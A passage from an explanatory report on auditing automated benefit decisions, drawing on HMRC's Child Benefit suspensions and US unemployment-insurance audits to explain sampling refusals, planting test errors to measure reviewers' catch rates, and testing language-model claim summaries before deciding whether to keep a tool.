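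In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families (90%) were eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from there, which may have been too few to reveal the problem with journeys through Dublin. But 140 cases are enough to reveal an error rate close to 90% if someone looks at them separately. The pilot's early payroll check may have hidden the problem by removing many of those families before HMRC wrote to them.

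HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025. It trained its new staff to do a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, and gave claimants four more weeks to reply. When it restarted in March 2026, it made larger changes:

- Families have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payment, and another month before it makes a final decision.
- The payroll check comes first again, and the travel data include ferries and trains.
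- HMRC leaves out people who travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland, and children born after the parent's absence.
- The first form has 15 questions instead of as many as 73, and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.
- HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case.

By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed enquiries involved ineligible claimants, an improvement on 39%, but the share may change as HMRC closes the cases of people who don't reply. The payroll check can't clear parents who are self-employed or living on benefits.

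Because payments continue, a family that HMRC flags by mistake now gets a letter and keeps its income, although this doesn't make the travel data more accurate. The cost is fairly small. A family with the average 1.7 children receives about £170 a month at 2026–27 rates, so an extra month for all 9,300 ineligible families would have cost about £1.6 million, compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the exercise saved. By stopping payments immediately, HMRC withheld about £2.4 million from the 14,400 eligible families for each month they went without.

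### Checking a sample of refusals

An agency can estimate how many eligible people it turns away by re-examining a random sample of refusals. The auditor should contact the claimant, collect missing documents and work out afresh whether they were eligible. Rereading the file isn't enough, because it may contain the same mistake as the decision.

American states already audit unemployment insurance decisions by having independent investigators check random samples of paid and denied claims every week, according to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary*. *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), by the American workers' rights group NELP, reports that a national average of about 18% of denials based on past earnings were improper in 2020. So were 10% of denials based on how the person left their job and 13%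 of those made for other reasons, such as not looking for work. In New Mexico, 45% of the earnings denials were improper.

Suppose an agency audits 400 refusals and finds that 30 were wrong, an error rate of 7.5%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.075 × 0.925 / 400) ≈ 0.026

The true rate is therefore probably between 4.9% and 10.1%. If the agency refused 50,000 people that year, it wrongly refused between about 2,450 and 5,050 of them. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many cases.

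A sample large enough for the whole agency can be too small for one group. If only 40 of the 400 refusals concern people who need an interpreter, the margin of error for them is about eight percentage points, which is larger than the error rate. The agency would have to deliberately sample more of their cases. NELP points out that states would need to collect more data to compare improper denials by race or language.

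The auditor should record whether the person was eligible as well as whether the official followed the rules. Missouri's refusals for missed interviews could look correct on paper even if the applicants had spent hours on hold. HMRC could learn a lot by auditing a sample of the families it recorded as ineligible because they did not reply.

Even a good audit misses people who gave up before the agency reached a decision. It also can't show how much the reviewers contributed, because a 7.5% error rate could come from an accurate tool with careless reviewers or a poor tool with excellent ones.

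### Planting errors in the queue

An agency can measure the catch rate directly by adding test cases with known errors to its officials' ordinary work. It can build these cases from old files whose facts are already established, and remove them before they affect a real claimant. If officials correct 18 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 43%. This estimate is imprecise but enough to reject a claim that reviewers catch most errors. At the invented agency, with its 4,900 wrong flags, that interval would mean that about 2,800 to 3,900 eligible people still lose their benefit.

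*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, using four copies of each paper. One copy was clean, and each of the others contained only a few planted errors, which ranged from subtle to blatant. A benefits agency testing its officials this way also needs clean cases, or an official who rejects every output will get a perfect score. It should report results for subtle and obvious errors separately, since officials may catch a missing signature but overlook a payslip from the wrong year.

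Planted errors should also be rare, because an official who finds one in every other file will become more suspicious than usual. If one case in 50 contains an error, 60 errors require 3,000 cases, which 20 officials handling 25 cases a day would finish in six days. The agency should tell staff that it runs such tests but not which cases are tests. It shouldn't use the results to punish individuals, because officials who fear punishment might start rejecting outputs just to be safe.

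*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) acknowledges that invented errors may not resemble real ones. An agency can reduce this problem by copying errors found in its audit of refusals and adding some that the audit could easily have missed.

The agency should repeat the test whenever it changes the tool. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people caught a smaller share of a face recognition system's false matches when it ran at higher security settings. The likely reason is that a stricter system removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the lookalikes. A better benefits tool could also leave reviewers with errors that are harder to spot, so last year's catch rate may no longer apply.

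### Why cheaper measures won't do

Agencies already count overrides, appeals and complaints, but an override rate can't replace a catch rate because it doesn't show how many outputs were wrong or whether the overrides were right. It is still useful as a warning sign. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that if overrides suddenly drop, senior staff should find out why.

Appeals reveal only the errors that people contest. Daw and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued that burdensome appeals bring a small fraction of an agency's mistakes to light. In HMRC's pilot, claimants overturned about 14% of the findings of ineligibility, according to The Detail. That figure is best read as a minimum for HMRC's error rate.

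Complaints can be even more misleading. While HMRC was suspending thousands of payments, the number of complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, so an agency that watched only complaints would have seen nothing wrong. The calls HMRC handled from affected families did rise, from about four a week for every 100 open enquiries in mid-September 2025 to 19 by early November.

Staff may believe they are catching errors when they are not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people who supervised an AI system as it wrote software. They were confident even as they missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. Caseworkers could likewise report in a survey that they are satisfied while still missing errors.

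### Testing a model that summarises claims

An agency that uses a language model to summarise claims should run both tests, paying particular attention to what the summaries leave out. It could collect 60 old files that each contain one decisive document, like the employer's letter in the invented Californian case, and prepare summaries that omit that document. Other test summaries should contain a wrong figure or an out-of-date fact, and some should be correct.

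The agency would then randomly assign officials to work with the file alone or with the file and a summary. It should compare their wrong refusals, wrong approvals and time per case. This comparison shows whether the summary improves decisions, which a catch rate alone can't show because it could look good even if officials did better without the model.

The agency also has to measure how often the model omits something important. Suppose it does so in 3% of files and officials notice 30% of those omissions. Out of 100,000 claims, 3,000 summaries would have important omissions and 2,100 would lead to wrong decisions. If officials who read the files themselves would have missed the decisive document in only 1,500 cases, the model has added 600 errors, even if it saves a lot of time.

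A second language model could check the summaries against the files, but the agency would have to test that model too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, every AI system struggled to notice what was missing. The agency also shouldn't choose between models on accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39% of one system's work but only 30% of the other's.

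Some agencies may send officials only the outputs that the model marks as uncertain. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight then depends on which outputs reach a reviewer as well as how good the reviewer is. Such an agency must therefore plant errors in summaries the model is confident about, including those nobody would normally read.

### When to stop, and when not to start

Before an agency sees any test results, it should decide which ones would make it stop using the tool, because once it has paid for the software it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Suppose it will accept wrong decisions caused by omissions in at most 1% of claims. If the model makes a serious omission in 3% of files, officials have to catch at least two thirds of those omissions. If they catch 18 of 60, they clearly fall short, since even the top of the interval is 43%. The agency should then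 withdraw the summaries or make them much more accurate.

It should also stop, even when average results are good, if officials make more wrong refusals with the model than without it or miss far more errors for one group of claimants than for others.

An agency can stop a tool more easily while it still handles few cases. HMRC opened 268 enquiries in the week of 8 September 2025, and six weeks later it opened 5,240. By the time it recognised the problem and paused, it had suspended almost 24,000 payments. It restarted at 50 a week. At that rate, a fault that went unnoticed for a month would have affected about 200 families.

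The agency also needs a way to work without the tool. An agency that has dismissed its experienced caseworkers may be unable to switch the tool off even after it fails a test. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff be able to return quickly to a process that doesn't use it. They also suggest that, if oversight falls behind and delays decisions, the agency consider presuming that applicants qualify. That would lead to some overpayments, but the agency would bear the cost of its own backlog.

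Sometimes it is better not to use a tool at all. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that the most effective way to limit harm is to ask whether an algorithm suits the task, and to avoid it if it doesn't. They doubt that software can properly judge whether someone needs a service or intended to deceive the government. An agency should also avoid data that cannot establish what the law requires, such as the averaged incomes Australia used.

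A tool can also be the wrong solution to a real problem. Missouri's applicants mainly needed someone to answer the telephone. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban similarly argue that the money spent on chatbots that don't work well would often be better spent on staff.

An agency that can't afford proper review could still use its data to find people who are missing out on benefits. Some American states and counties already use software to identify people who probably qualify for a benefit they haven't claimed. A wrong match may waste postage and disappoint someone who applies, but it doesn't take away money that a family is living on.
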